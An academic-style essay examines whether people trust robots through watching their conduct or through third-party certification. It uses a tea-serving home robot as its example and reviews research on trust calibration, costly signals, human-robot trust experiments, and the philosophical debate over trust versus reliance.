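# Trusting a robot for its own conduct, and trusting it because others have verified it

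## Two grounds for trusting a robot

Trust in a robot is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what the robot does because she expects it to act as it should. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists all study it, and much of their work starts from older research on how people trust one another. A person may trust a robot because she has watched it work and formed her own view of it, or because she takes the word of somebody else who has tested it and vouched for it.

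A home robot might bring an elderly woman hot drinks several times a day, setting each cup down a few inches from her arm. A spill could scald her badly. She is the trustor, the person who decides whether to depend on the robot. She might justify her trust by the forty cups it has brought without spilling and the way it halts when she reaches across its path. She might also point to a mark on its base that stands for a certification, a formal statement by an authorised body that the product meets a published standard. Many owners would have a little of both kinds of evidence and would never have asked themselves which one they were relying on.

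### What trust is, and what it is trust in

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2021) starts from a definition that sociologists use for people, on which one person trusts another when she expects the other to serve her interests and lets herself be vulnerable to what the other does. Trust therefore requires risk, and the trustor has to see the risk herself, which means she thinks some unwelcome event is possible. If the robot brings an empty plastic beaker, the woman may think well of it, but she isn't trusting it with anything. The paper concludes that an experiment asking people whether they trust a system on some trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Distrust, on this account, is also a belief, so it differs from a lack of trust. A woman who sends the robot away because she expects a spill distrusts it, while one who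 unpacked it this morning and has no opinion merely lacks trust.

Reliance, unlike trust, means depending on something to work with no expectation about its motives or commitments, as people depend on a stool to hold their weight. When the stool breaks, they are hurt, but they don't feel betrayed. Jacovi and Miller prefer to speak of trust in AI because people attribute intentions to AI systems, whether or not the systems have any. Some philosophers, though, hold that a machine can only be relied on, not trusted.

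Drawing on the philosophers Hawley and Tallant, Jacovi and Miller argue that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep a particular contract, which is a stated or implied commitment about its behaviour. They argue that anyone who discusses such trust should say which contract they mean. One contract for the drinks robot is that it spills no hot liquid on the woman, and another is that its camera records nothing in her bedroom. She may well trust it on the first and distrust it on the second. A contract also applies to a particular context, since the robot may be steady on floorboards but unsteady on a rug.

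They illustrate why this matters with a classifier that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows that its errors cluster in certain kinds of case, a user can tell when to believe it, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Similarly, if a robot spills tea on half its trips and the woman notices that every spill happens at the raised sill of the kitchen door, she can still use it for trips that don't cross the sill.

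Trustworthiness is the robot's actual ability and disposition to do what she trusts it to do, regardless of what anyone believes. Jacovi and Miller define it by capability alone, but disposition matters too, because a robot that is able to keep a cup level might still run software that gives up steadiness for speed when the battery is low. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychology, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) note that many psychologists use the same word for the impression of trustworthiness that an observer forms. A robot can seem more or less trustworthy than it is. People form impressions of character from very slight cues, often automatically, and they do this with machines as well as with each other.

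Calibration is how well trust matches trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the robot's trustworthiness, and it leads the woman to leave her hand where the cup is about to land. Too little trust is also a problem, because she then gets up and carries the kettle herself.

### Warranted trust, and a test for it

Trust can still match a robot's trustworthiness by luck. Suppose the robot is very steady, but the woman trusts it because it has a gentle voice. Her level of trust is about right, but it would be just as high if the robot were clumsy. Jacovi and Miller therefore define trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. Their example is a well-made screen interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together because both come from large budgets. But improving the interface does not improve the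 model's predictions, so trust based on the interface is unwarranted even when the model is excellent. Jacovi and Miller cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues of a clinical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy.

Sociologists usually consider trust between people justified if the trusted person did not betray it. Jacovi and Miller reject this definition for AI. A person who intends to keep a promise, and is able to, may catch a cold and be unable to keep it, which makes it hard to say whether she was trustworthy. They argue that a stricter causal definition is available for an AI system because it has no real intent and its capabilities are well defined. The claim about capabilities seems too confident for a robot that shares a hallway with a dog. But the causal definition handles collisions with the dog better than the sociologists'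 definition, because a single spill after an unavoidable collision leaves the woman's trust as warranted as it was before.

The definition yields a procedure in three steps:

1. Measure how much the person trusts the system.
2. Change the system's real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it or by improving it.
3. Measure the trust again.

The size of the change in trust indicates how far the trust was warranted. For the drinks robot, a researcher might record how the woman rates it and whether she keeps her arm on the armrest as the cup arrives. Technicians then loosen the control that keeps the tray level, so that some tea spills on one trip in five, and a week later the researcher repeats the measurements. If neither measurement has changed, her trust was based on something other than the robot's steadiness.

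Carrying this out would be difficult. Filling the cups with lukewarm water would prevent burns, but if the woman knows about the water she is no longer vulnerable and there is no trust to measure, and if she doesn't know, the researcher is deceiving her. The result of step three would also depend on the measure, since she might praise the robot while moving her arm away from it. Everett and colleagues report that people often say they trust an AI system and then don't use it. There is some evidence of the reverse too: in one cross-cultural study, still a preprint, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements about equally on the advice of either. Jacovi and Miller themselves describe methods for evaluating warrant as underdeveloped, and they mention an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists came to trust models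 without warrant.

The two grounds for trust also differ in how soon a fault can affect them. If the woman trusts the robot because she has watched it, she may learn of the loosened tray from wet saucers within days. If she trusts it because of the certificate, her trust won't change until someone re-examines the robot and withdraws the mark. Jacovi and Miller require only that a change in trustworthiness could in theory change the trust, so either kind can pass the test. In practice, though, she may never see a fault that shows only at the kitchen sill at night, and the certifier may never test the robot again.

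### Three meanings of "intrinsic trust"

The term "intrinsic trust" already has two established meanings, which differ from each other. Neither is the trust that comes from watching the robot, though "intrinsic" would be a natural name for it.

The older distinction comes from the food trade. Hofstede (2006), in *Intrinsic and Enforceable Trust*, modelled trust between firms as either intrinsic or enforceable. Hofstede, Oosterkamp and colleagues (2009), in *A process perspective on trust building in B2B*, listed what each kind rests on when a buyer is looking for a new supplier. Enforceable trust rests on contracts, legal enforcement, certification, monitoring and reputation, and intrinsic trust on a sense of duty, bonds of kinship, empathy and transparency. The distinction depends on whether the supplier behaves well from inclination or because misbehaving would have bad consequences for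 him, regardless of who checks his conduct. One of their cases is a large fruit processor that puts more weight on its own inspections than on outside certificates. They still count its trust as mainly enforceable; intrinsic trust has to be earned later, after a first year of trading.

A trading game from the same line of research shows how checking can replace trust in a seller altogether. Players trade goods of hidden quality and can pay an agency to trace what the goods really are. In the computer version that *Simulation of the Trust and Tracing Game for Supply Chains and Networks* describes, a buyer estimates the probability of being cheated as

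*p* = *q* × *c* × (1 − *t*)

where *t* is the buyer's trust in the seller, from 0 to 1; *q* is 1 if the seller claims high quality and 0 otherwise; and *c* is 1 for uncertified goods and 0 for certified ones. With a certificate the product is zero whatever *t* may be. When buyers began with full trust there were about 6 later traces for every 100 uncertified high-quality purchases, and when they began with none there were about 74. (The modellers built much of that gap in, since they made the chance of a trace fall as trust rises.) The formula has no term for trust in the tracing agency, because in the game the agency always reports the true quality.

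Among people, checking also sends a message. In live sessions of the game, Dutch players hardly ever ordered a trace because it would have shown the seller that they distrusted him, while an American middleman had his goods traced in advance and shouted about it. This does not carry over neatly to the drinks robot, which takes no offence at an inspection and has no income to lose if it spills. Any penalties fall on its maker, so Hofstede's enforceable trust would here be largely trust in a company.

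The second established use is Jacovi and Miller's, which they say in a footnote is unrelated to Hofstede's. For them, trust is intrinsic when the system's observable reasoning matches the user's existing idea of good reasoning. The user therefore has to understand how the system really decides and have some prior idea of how it should. A layman can easily read a small decision tree about a specialist subject, but he gains no intrinsic trust from it because he has nothing to compare it with. Their analogy is a doctor who backs up her claims by citing respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from outward behaviour, which they illustrate with both a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses and a doctor who graduated from an institute known for examining its students rigorously.

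Those two doctors belong in different categories when we compare observation with outside verification. A patient can see for herself that one doctor's diagnoses were right, but she depends on examiners when she trusts the other for a diploma. Jacovi and Miller group the two together because they sort evidence by what it is about, whereas the contrast that matters for the woman in the chair is who gathered it. We can call her trust intrinsic when it rests on the robot's own observed conduct, including how it visibly decides, and externally grounded when it rests on a third party's test, certificate, audit or guarantee. The two ways of sorting are independent, so combining them gives four cases.

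| Who gathers the evidence | Evidence about how the robot decides | Evidence about results |
|---|---|---|
| The trustor | A visible explanation: a display shows that the robot has stopped because her arm is in its path | A watched delivery: the tea arrives unspilled |
| A third party | A design audit: engineers examine the control software and the rules for stopping | A certification test: a laboratory runs many deliveries and counts the spills |

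Intrinsic trust, as just defined, covers the whole upper row of the table. Jacovi and Miller use the term for the left-hand column, and count both the watched delivery and the laboratory test as extrinsic. Hofstede's distinction isn't in the table because it concerns what keeps a supplier honest.

None of the distinctions in the table is sharp. Watching a delivery, for example, seldom gives evidence about results alone. Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, describe someone watching a robot pour water into a glass. The observer already has a mental model of how pouring should go, based on the robot's looks, her past dealings with it and her knowledge of how people pour. She compares the robot's first movements with this model. If they match, she becomes less uncertain, credits the robot with the hidden qualities the task needs, and predicts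 success before any water reaches the glass. The woman in the chair does much the same when the robot slows down at the rug.

Smooth movement may be no better a sign of a trustworthy robot than a handsome interface is of a trustworthy classifier. She can learn something from it only if clumsy robots are less likely to move smoothly. Conduct is diagnostic when a trustworthy robot is much more likely to show it than an untrustworthy one, and slowing down for the rug is probably a better candidate than a graceful arm. Bisconti and colleagues instead treat trustworthiness as something that observers attribute to a system when it meets their expectations, and keep the word "intrinsic" for its technical characteristics. That is a reasonable way to study acceptance, but it makes it awkward to say that an observer has attributed trustworthiness to a robot that will scald her.

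The line between the rows is no firmer. A certifier also observes conduct. The laboratory that counts spills watches deliveries, as the woman does, but it watches more of them and chooses the conditions. A visible explanation is useful only if the display reports the real reason for the stop, and the woman relies on the maker's word that it does. An operating record, meaning the accumulated successes and failures in real use of a robot or of robots running the same software, can belong to both rows. The woman saw forty of the deliveries herself. If the maker's log holds a million more from other people's homes, those are also conduct, but she has seen none of them.

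More things have to hold in the lower row than in the upper. Jacovi and Miller point out that extrinsic trust needs both a trustworthy system and a trustworthy evaluation: the cases examined must resemble the cases to come, conditions must not drift too far, and passing must really mean that the system can keep the contract. Her forty cups have to meet those requirements just as the laboratory's do, and forty afternoon deliveries are weak evidence about the first one at night. But with the certificate she must also believe that the people who ran the test were competent and reported it honestly, which she usually can't check by looking at the robot. Jacovi and Miller remark that what makes an expert trustworthy for this purpose is a question about trust between people.

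## How people earn trust from one another

People cannot see one another's honesty or goodwill, so they infer these qualities from how someone has behaved, what sort of person he seems to be, or what others will vouch for. In *Production of Trust*, the sociologist Zucker (1985) used this division to explain how the American economy changed between 1840 and 1920. Her first source of trust is past exchange, as when a grocer gives credit to a customer who has always paid. Her second is shared characteristics such as family, religion or ethnic background, which lead people to expect that a stranger will follow familiar rules. The third is institutions, which include professional licences and agents who hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. Zucker argued that immigration, internal migration and the rapid turnover of firms weakened the first two sources, because more people had to deal with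 strangers unlike themselves, and that much of people's trust then came to depend on institutions instead.

Sociologists now call these three kinds of trust process-based, characteristics-based and institution-based. *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, 2017), which Zucker co-wrote, proposes that firms need different sources of trust depending on how unsure they are of a product and of a partner's performance.

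Her first and third sources resemble the two grounds on which the woman in the chair trusts her drinks robot. The forty cups are past exchange, and the mark on the base is an institution's assurance. Something like the second source may also apply. A robot has no family or religion, but its maker can give it a human voice, a face and a local accent, and these may produce some of the ease that people feel with others like themselves.

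### From single acts to a judgement of character

Past exchange produces trust only if the trustor draws some conclusion from it. The best-known account of what she concludes comes from a management research paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), in which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed that people judge a trustee on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the matter at hand. Benevolence is goodwill towards the trustor, beyond any profit for the trustee. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trustor accepts. If a human carer brought the woman her tea, she would want him to have a steady hand, to care whether he scalded her, and to admit it if he had forgotten her tablets. He could easily have one of these qualities without the others.

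In the model, these judgements combine with the trustor's general readiness to trust people. She then weighs the risk, and if she takes it, the outcome affects her opinion of the trustee. Mayer and his colleagues expected integrity to matter most at the start, because she can hear about a newcomer's honesty before she knows him. They expected benevolence to matter more once she has seen how he treats her.

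Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, in *Trust in close relationships* (1985), described a different progression, in which the trustor goes further and further beyond what she has seen:

1. Predictability. She expects him to act as he has acted before, because his behaviour has been consistent.
2. Dependability. She stops thinking about separate acts and credits him with a reliable character, especially after occasions on which he could have hurt her.
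3. Faith. She feels sure of him in situations that have no precedent in their life together.

Their questionnaire (York University keeps a copy) makes the last two stages more concrete. In two items on dependability, the respondent says whether her partner keeps promises and whether she believes him even when his excuses sound unlikely. In an item on faith, she says whether she feels secure with him when facing something new.

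Rempel and his co-authors tested the scheme by surveying established couples, and the answers did fall into three distinct components. Love and happiness were most closely associated with faith, and with the belief that both partners were in the relationship for its own sake. The idea that trust develops in this order remains a plausible theory, because the researchers didn't observe the couples passing from one stage to the next.

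Bonnie Muir, who studied the operators of automated plants, extended the three stages to machines in papers published in 1987 and 1994. On her account, an operator first learns what the machine does under given conditions, then comes to think of it as reliable in general, and finally depends on it in conditions she has never seen it handle. When Muir and Neville Moray tested this on a simulated pasteurising plant in 1996, the order seemed to be reversed, with faith mattering most at first and predictability only later. Someone who sits down at an industrial control panel assumes that competent engineers designed and tested it, but she would not assume anything like that about a stranger. Much of the early faith in a machine may therefore be faith in the people behind it, which makes it externally grounded trust that she later replaces or confirms by watching the machine.

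### Why costly conduct tells more

The step from predictability to dependability is hard because a kind person and someone who is kind only when it's convenient behave alike most of the time, and differ when kindness becomes inconvenient. Psychologists call a situation an interdependence dilemma when what suits one partner best is bad for the other or for the couple. Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) studied why, in these dilemmas, some partners in close relationships give up an immediate advantage for the sake of the relationship while others don't. When both partners want the same thing, one who acts well may be looking after only himself, so the other learns very little about his motives.

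Their model describes a cycle. A person who depends on a relationship becomes committed to it, and commitment makes her willing to accommodate her partner or make sacrifices. If he notices, he trusts her more and lets himself depend on her more, which strengthens his own commitment. Two studies that followed couples over time supported the model well. A sacrifice earns trust only if the partner perceives it, and presumably one he only imagines earns as much as a real one.

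The same goes for the human carer. The woman learns more about him when he misses his bus one evening to cool a scald on her wrist than when he is cheerful from nine to five, which shows only that he does what his employer pays him for.

Taxi drivers have to decide within seconds whether to trust people they may never have met. In *Streetwise* (2005), Diego Gambetta and Heather Hamill studied how drivers in New York and Belfast decide whom to let into the cab. A mistake could be fatal, since robbers attacked drivers in New York and paramilitaries had murdered them in Belfast. A driver wants to know whether a passenger is honest but can see only signs of honesty, which a robber has good reason to copy. Gambetta and Hamill call someone who copies these signs a mimic.

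The value of a sign depends on what it costs to produce and who has to pay. Let *v*<sub>h</sub> be what getting into the cab is worth to an honest passenger and *v*<sub>r</sub> what it is worth to a robber, and let *c*<sub>h</sub> and *c*<sub>r</sub> be what the sign costs each of them. The sign separates the two completely if

*c*<sub>h</sub> < *v*<sub>h</sub> and *c*<sub>r</sub> > *v*<sub>r</sub>

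so that it is worth showing for the honest passenger and not worth faking for the robber. A smile fails this test because it costs both of them nothing. Looking seventy passes it fairly well, since a man of twenty would need a great deal of make-up, and drivers do tend to prefer older passengers to younger ones. Suppose also that a dispatcher will send a cab only to callers who ring from a home telephone and give their address. An honest caller loses a few seconds, whereas a robber hands the police his address.

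The telephone call also shows that a sign is informative when an untrustworthy person would find it too burdensome to give, not whenever it is a burden to the person giving it. It may be almost no burden to a trustworthy person. The same is true of a sacrifice in a marriage. Giving up a job abroad may be well worth it to a committed husband, but a husband who is close to leaving would lose more by it than the marriage is worth to him.

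Ability is easier to judge than goodwill for the same reason. A carer who can't hold a tray level can't easily fake carrying a full cup across the room without spilling, because carrying it takes the skill being judged. But a carer can ask the woman how she slept without caring about her, so the question is weaker evidence of goodwill.

### What carries over to robots

The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* treats competence and warmth as central both to trust between people and to trust in automation. Warmth here means perceived good intentions, which is close to Mayer's benevolence. Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021) tested the two qualities separately in two online experiments, reported in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* Participants watched a roughly one-minute video of a humanoid service robot taking part in a shell game, where someone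 hides a small object under one of three shells and shuffles them.

In the first experiment, with 155 participants, the robot guessed where the object was. The competent version was right three times out of four, and the incompetent version once. Participants then rated how much faith they would have in the robot's advice (from 1 to 7) and how trustworthy it seemed (from 1 to 5). The competent robot scored 3.03 against 2.10 on faith and 3.23 against 2.70 on trustworthiness. A robot choosing at random would get at least three out of four right about one time in nine, so participants were basing their ratings on weak evidence. But the differences were modest, and even the competent robot scored below the midpoint of the faith scale.

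In the second experiment, 157 participants saw the robot advise a human player. The warm version sympathised when he lost, gave him correct advice and cheered when he won, while the cold version belittled him, misled him and gloated. The warm robot scored 3.37 on trustworthiness and the cold one 2.22, the largest difference in either experiment. The gap in faith in the robot's advice was smaller, at 3.40 to 2.90. The trustworthiness result is close to true by definition, since participants were rating whether the robot was honest and truthful, and the cold robot had just deceived the player.

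Both experiments also varied how humanlike the robot seemed. In one version it had a name, a voice and gestures, and in the other it displayed its answers on a tablet. The version made no significant difference to either measure of trust, although people who found the robot more humanlike weighed its competence and warmth somewhat differently when rating its trustworthiness.

So viewers responded to a robot's competence and apparent intention in the direction that theories of trust between people predict. But they risked nothing, so by Jacovi and Miller's standard their ratings don't measure trust. Christoforakos and her colleagues also showed no video with a human player in the robot's place, so we can't tell from their results whether viewers weigh these qualities equally in robots and people.

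*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, made the direct comparison. Forty people aged 18 to 27 followed spoken instructions to build figures out of blocks. Twenty worked with a human teammate and 20 with Navel, a robot with humanlike features. Each participant sat back to back with their teammate. The human teammate followed a script and imitated the robot's limitations, for example by pausing before each answer and taking questions only at fixed points.

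In the first of three rounds, the teammate gave correct instructions. In the second, the teammate left out a block and afterwards admitted the mistake. Before the third, the teammate apologised, explained what had gone wrong and promised to take more care, and then gave correct instructions again. After every round, participants filled in a questionnaire on the teammate's benevolence and competence and on their own willingness to depend on the teammate. The mean scores were as follows.

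| Measure | Teammate | After the first round | After the mistake | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| | Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Willingness to depend | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

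Trust fell more for the human than for the robot. Guo had expected the opposite, because earlier research suggested that people expect automated systems to be nearly perfect. In her statistical model, overall trust fell by 1.29 points for the human and 0.34 for the robot. The 95% credible interval for the robot's fall (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model) just includes zero.

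These results don't show that people forgive robots more easily. The overall score is effectively the average of its three parts, and on competence the two teammates lost almost the same amount, about two points each. Nearly half of the difference in the overall fall comes from benevolence, where the robot's score rose by more than a point in the round when it made its mistake. Most of the rest comes from willingness to depend, where the human started higher but the two were almost level after the mistake, at 4.35 and 4.34.

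The robot may have come to seem kinder because participants had spent longer with it, or because they had just heard it take the blame. *Understanding The Development of Human Trust in Social Robots* (Ning, 2025), another Delft thesis, supports the first explanation. Participants held three conversations with a social robot over a set of cards. Their emotional trust in it rose with each conversation, while their trust in its ability hardly changed. A more sociable manner raised both kinds of trust. The robot had given up nothing for anyone, so if the theory of costly signs describes how people ought to judge goodwill, some participants trusted the robot's goodwill more than they should have.

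Guo writes that trust in the human never fully recovered. The estimated shortfall is 0.18 points, but the interval runs from 0.55 below the starting level to 0.19 above it, so there may have been no shortfall. There is stronger evidence that trust in the robot ended higher than it began, since it rose by 0.48 points and the interval excludes zero. Participants still ended up clearly less willing to depend on the robot than on the human, by about three quarters of a point.

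The experiment can't separate the apology from the good conduct that came after it, because everyone received both. By the reasoning about cheap signs, an apology should do little unless the next round bears it out, and some participants seem to have felt this about the robot. One wrote that it had been willing to shoulder the blame but doubted whether it understood what had gone wrong. People teased the human teammate for forgetting the block, whereas they asked the robot to explain how it had happened. (In these exchanges the experimenter was controlling the robot's speech.)

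There are other reasons for caution. Guo recruited participants through friends and their wider circles, and her sister was one of the people who played the human teammate. Navel sometimes failed to pick up what people said, which may partly explain its low starting score. The worst possible outcome was a wrongly built figure, and no participant was close in age to the woman in the chair.

The teammates in these studies all had at least a short history with the person judging them. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, studied what people rely on when they have no history with a robot. They showed 46 people videos of a robot giving an instruction, and asked whether they would obey and why. One robot was roughly human in shape and the other was a small box on wheels. In a fire, 93% said they would follow the humanlike robot and 79% the box. When told to hand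 over an identity document, only 25% would give it to the humanlike robot and 38% to the box. More people would also unplug a cable for the box (88%) than for the humanlike robot (66%).

Participants said that the larger robot's broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide, and that the small one was cute. Several took smooth movement as a sign that a robot knew what it was doing. A wary taxi driver would discount evidence like broad shoulders, because any manufacturer can give them to a robot. The answers were hypothetical, and Weerawardhana and her colleagues warn that people may comply with a robot for reasons unrelated to trust, such as the situation or something they once saw in a film. Still, the answers suggest that Zucker's second source of trust applies to robots, and that it rests on looks.

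### Where the analogy weakens

The experiments measure how people respond to robots, not whether those responses are justified. The same conduct may be good evidence that a person is trustworthy but poor evidence that a robot is.

If the drinks robot waits two minutes for the woman to move her arm, her tea gets cold, but the robot gives up nothing it wanted. A busy carer who waited as long would be making a small sacrifice. A machine that gives up nothing can't show goodwill through sacrifice, so the reasoning about marriages and late buses mostly fails for it. The reasoning about ability still applies, because a clumsy robot, like a clumsy person, can't carry forty full cups without spilling, whatever its motives. The woman may also learn something about the company if it limits the robot's speed to prevent spills and sells fewer robots as a result, because the company has then made a sacrifice.

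Reputation also works differently for people and robots. A carer who hears that the woman has complained about him may be ashamed or worry about his next job, and she can count on this when she lets him into the house. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) describe a related effect from sociology, in which being trusted puts a person under an obligation and he may behave better because he feels it. A robot feels no such pressure, which is one of their reasons for doubting that "trust" is the right word for robots. The maker cares about its reputation, but it will notice one woman's complaint only if enough other customers make the same one.

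The robot takes no offence at being checked, which partly makes up for this. Wacquez and colleagues note that someone who trusts a person, by contrast, is expected to stop checking on him.

Unlike a person, a robot can also be copied. If ten thousand machines run the same software, other households' experience is evidence of what hers will do, whereas a carer's kindness to one client is at best weak evidence about his colleagues. But a fault in the software will be present in all ten thousand. Copying also makes mimicry easier. A person's aged appearance takes decades to develop, but a rival firm could give a cheap machine the same shell, voice and unhurried movements and leave out the control system that keeps the tray level. Recognising a robot is also less useful than recognising a person. A taxi driver who recognises a regular passenger can use everything he remembers about that passenger,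 but a robot's familiar shell may contain unfamiliar software.

Finally, a robot's maker can replace its software overnight. In Rempel's second stage, the trustor infers a dependable character from past acts. This is reasonable with people because adult character usually changes slowly, so a carer who has been patient for a year will probably be patient tomorrow. Before the woman draws the same conclusion about the robot, she needs some reason to think that what controls it has not changed since yesterday.

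## Whether a robot can be trusted or only relied on

Some philosophers reject the comparison between a drinks robot and a human carer. They argue that however well the robot behaves, the woman in the chair can't trust it but can only rely on it, as she relies on her kettle, and that if she trusts anyone, it must be the people who made it. On this view, intrinsic trust in a robot would be a category mistake, an idea applied to the wrong kind of thing. Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, describe a split between technical researchers, who regard trust as key to getting people to accept robots, and ethics scholars, who argue that people should not trust robots.

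### Goodwill and commitments

Most of the objectors build on Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). People can rely on one another's habits, fears or greed, but in her view they trust only when they rely on another person's goodwill towards them. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were not depending on his goodwill. After somebody poisons the food in a shop, a shopper may still buy food there if she thinks the new security guards will frighten the poisoner off. She no longer trusts other people, but relies on their fear.

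As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepting that another person could show you ill will, or too little goodwill, without expecting them to. She adds that the trustor usually hands over something she values, along with some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has exceeded that discretion, even if she meant well. The goodwill in Baier's account doesn't fit the robot, but the handing over of something valued, with discretion, fits rather well. The woman puts her arm within the robot's reach, and it selects the route and the moment to set down the cup.

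In 1996, Karen Jones made the expectation of goodwill more specific. Cogley's *Trust and the Trickster Problem* explains that, for Jones, a trustor is optimistic about another person's goodwill and competence, and also expects him to be motivated directly by the thought that she is counting on him. A carer meets this expectation when he hurries back from the chemist's because he knows the woman is waiting for her tea. Cogley objects that a swindler can have the same attitude toward his victim. The fraudster Bernie Madoff could tell an investor that a great deal would collapse without her money, and count on her wish to help him. If she refused, he would not be entitled to feel betrayed. Cogley concludes that trusting someone includes believing that one is entitled to rely on his goodwill.

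Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitments rather than goodwill. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts her example of someone who always brings too much lunch to work, so that a colleague can count on the leftovers. The colleague relies on him without trusting him, since he has promised nothing. If the two had planned to eat together, she could fairly expect an apology on a day when he brought no food. On Hawley's account, to distrust a person is to believe that she has a commitment and not rely on her to meet it. If robots have no commitments, the woman can't distrust the robot either, even when she sends it away because she expects a spill.

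### The objection in steps

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies these accounts to AI. He lists five components of trust between people: confidence in the other person, belief in their competence, vulnerability to their actions, the possibility of betrayal, and an expectation about their motives. The woman's dealings with the robot can include the first three. Ryan argues that the last two are missing with any present AI system, because such systems can't care about anyone or answer for what they do.

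1. To trust someone is to rely on him while expecting him to act from goodwill or to meet a commitment.
2. A robot has neither goodwill nor commitments.
3. Therefore a robot cannot deserve trust, and a person who trusts it has mistaken what it is.
4. She can still rely on the robot, and she can trust the people behind it, who are capable of both goodwill and commitment.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out a similar argument and point out that it doesn't imply that AI systems are untrustworthy. A malicious person is untrustworthy, but a system with no will is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as numbers have no colour.

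Ryan's claim that AI lacks even the capacity to be an object of trust is stronger than step 3. The two premises, about what the woman expects and what the robot has, don't establish it, because people often expect goodwill where there is none. The stronger claim needs the further premise that trust requires a real possibility of betrayal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts a premise of this kind but notes some resistance to it. Ryan himself says that people who claim to trust AI have misplaced their trust, which implies that they do trust it.

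Ryan argues that trust defined as a prediction from past behaviour is only reliance, so the definition doesn't escape the argument. He cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that people make peace treaties with those who have broken their trust before. She also observes that two competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but may still disagree about whether to trust him. These examples show that people can trust someone beyond his record or in spite of it, but not that trust never rests on a good record.

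Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, reaches the same conclusion as Ryan more quickly. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises, and since software is not a person's peer, nobody can trust it. The definition seems too narrow, because it leaves out a baby's trust in its mother. Bryson also argues, independently of this definition, that nobody should need to trust an AI system, because we can know how likely it is to perform its task and can hold the people behind it to account. But even if somebody knows the probability of a spill, the woman may not know it when she has to decide where to put her arm.

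The second premise is about present machines. Jones herself allowed for trust in "agents, natural or artificial". Zanotti and colleagues accept that a machine with consciousness and free will would arguably qualify for trust, though they regard such machines as conjecture. The drinks robot plainly lacks these capacities.

### Could a robot have commitments or goodwill?

One might object to the second premise that a robot acquires commitments from its job. A hospital receptionist has duties to patients who have never asked her to promise anything, because the duties come with the job. The drinks robot has a job too, and the woman thinks her tea ought to arrive unspilled, not just that it will.

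Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani have a theory that comes close to this. As Ryan describes it, they borrow the philosopher Margaret Walker's idea that people trust whole settings, such as a hospital or a city, out of habit and without singling out individuals. People expect those they meet there to follow the practices of the place. Buechner and Tavani argue that a network which people trust in this way can include artificial agents. Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025), in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?*, similarly propose, for care robots, thinking of trust as directed at teams of humans and robots.

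Buechner and Tavani give the example of a passenger who gets bad service on a flight and may resent the airline without resenting any member of its staff. Ryan replies that she had trusted the airline and not its separate parts, so the example gives no reason to trust the machines among those parts. His reply seems right about the drinks robot. A receptionist takes on the duties of her post by accepting it, and she could have turned it down, but the robot has accepted no duties. When its maker advertises that it won't spill, the maker makes a commitment about the robot's behaviour. Similarly, the contracts that Jacovi and Miller put at the centre of trust in AI can state exactly what the woman expects of the robot without making it a party to the agreement.

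A defender of robot commitments might point out that companies have commitments without being people, though even this is open to dispute. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, reports that Hawley doubted whether the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups, and he answers her with an account based on commitments. Even if he is right, his account doesn't obviously extend to robots. A company can consider a complaint, admit fault and pay for the treatment of a burn, whereas the drinks robot can at most play an apology that somebody wrote for it.

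Buechner has since made his own position harder to defend for machines. In *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* (2020), he adds self-trust to the conditions for trust and argues that trust needs a substantial self, one that cannot be reduced to relations between earlier and later mental states. He leaves it to another paper to show how artificial agents could take part in trust if no computer can have such a self.

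John Danaher's ethical behaviourism could support the claim that a robot has goodwill. He developed the theory, from 2019 on, in papers about whether robots can be friends and whether people have moral duties towards them. He argues that we can't observe other people's feelings directly, so we go by their behaviour, and we treat it as sufficient evidence even with a husband or wife. If a robot consistently behaves as a friend would, we should therefore treat it as a friend. His claim is that we have no better evidence than behaviour, not that friendship or feeling consists in it. Applied to trust, the theory would mean that years of considerate conduct could entitle the woman to believe that a robot cares about her.

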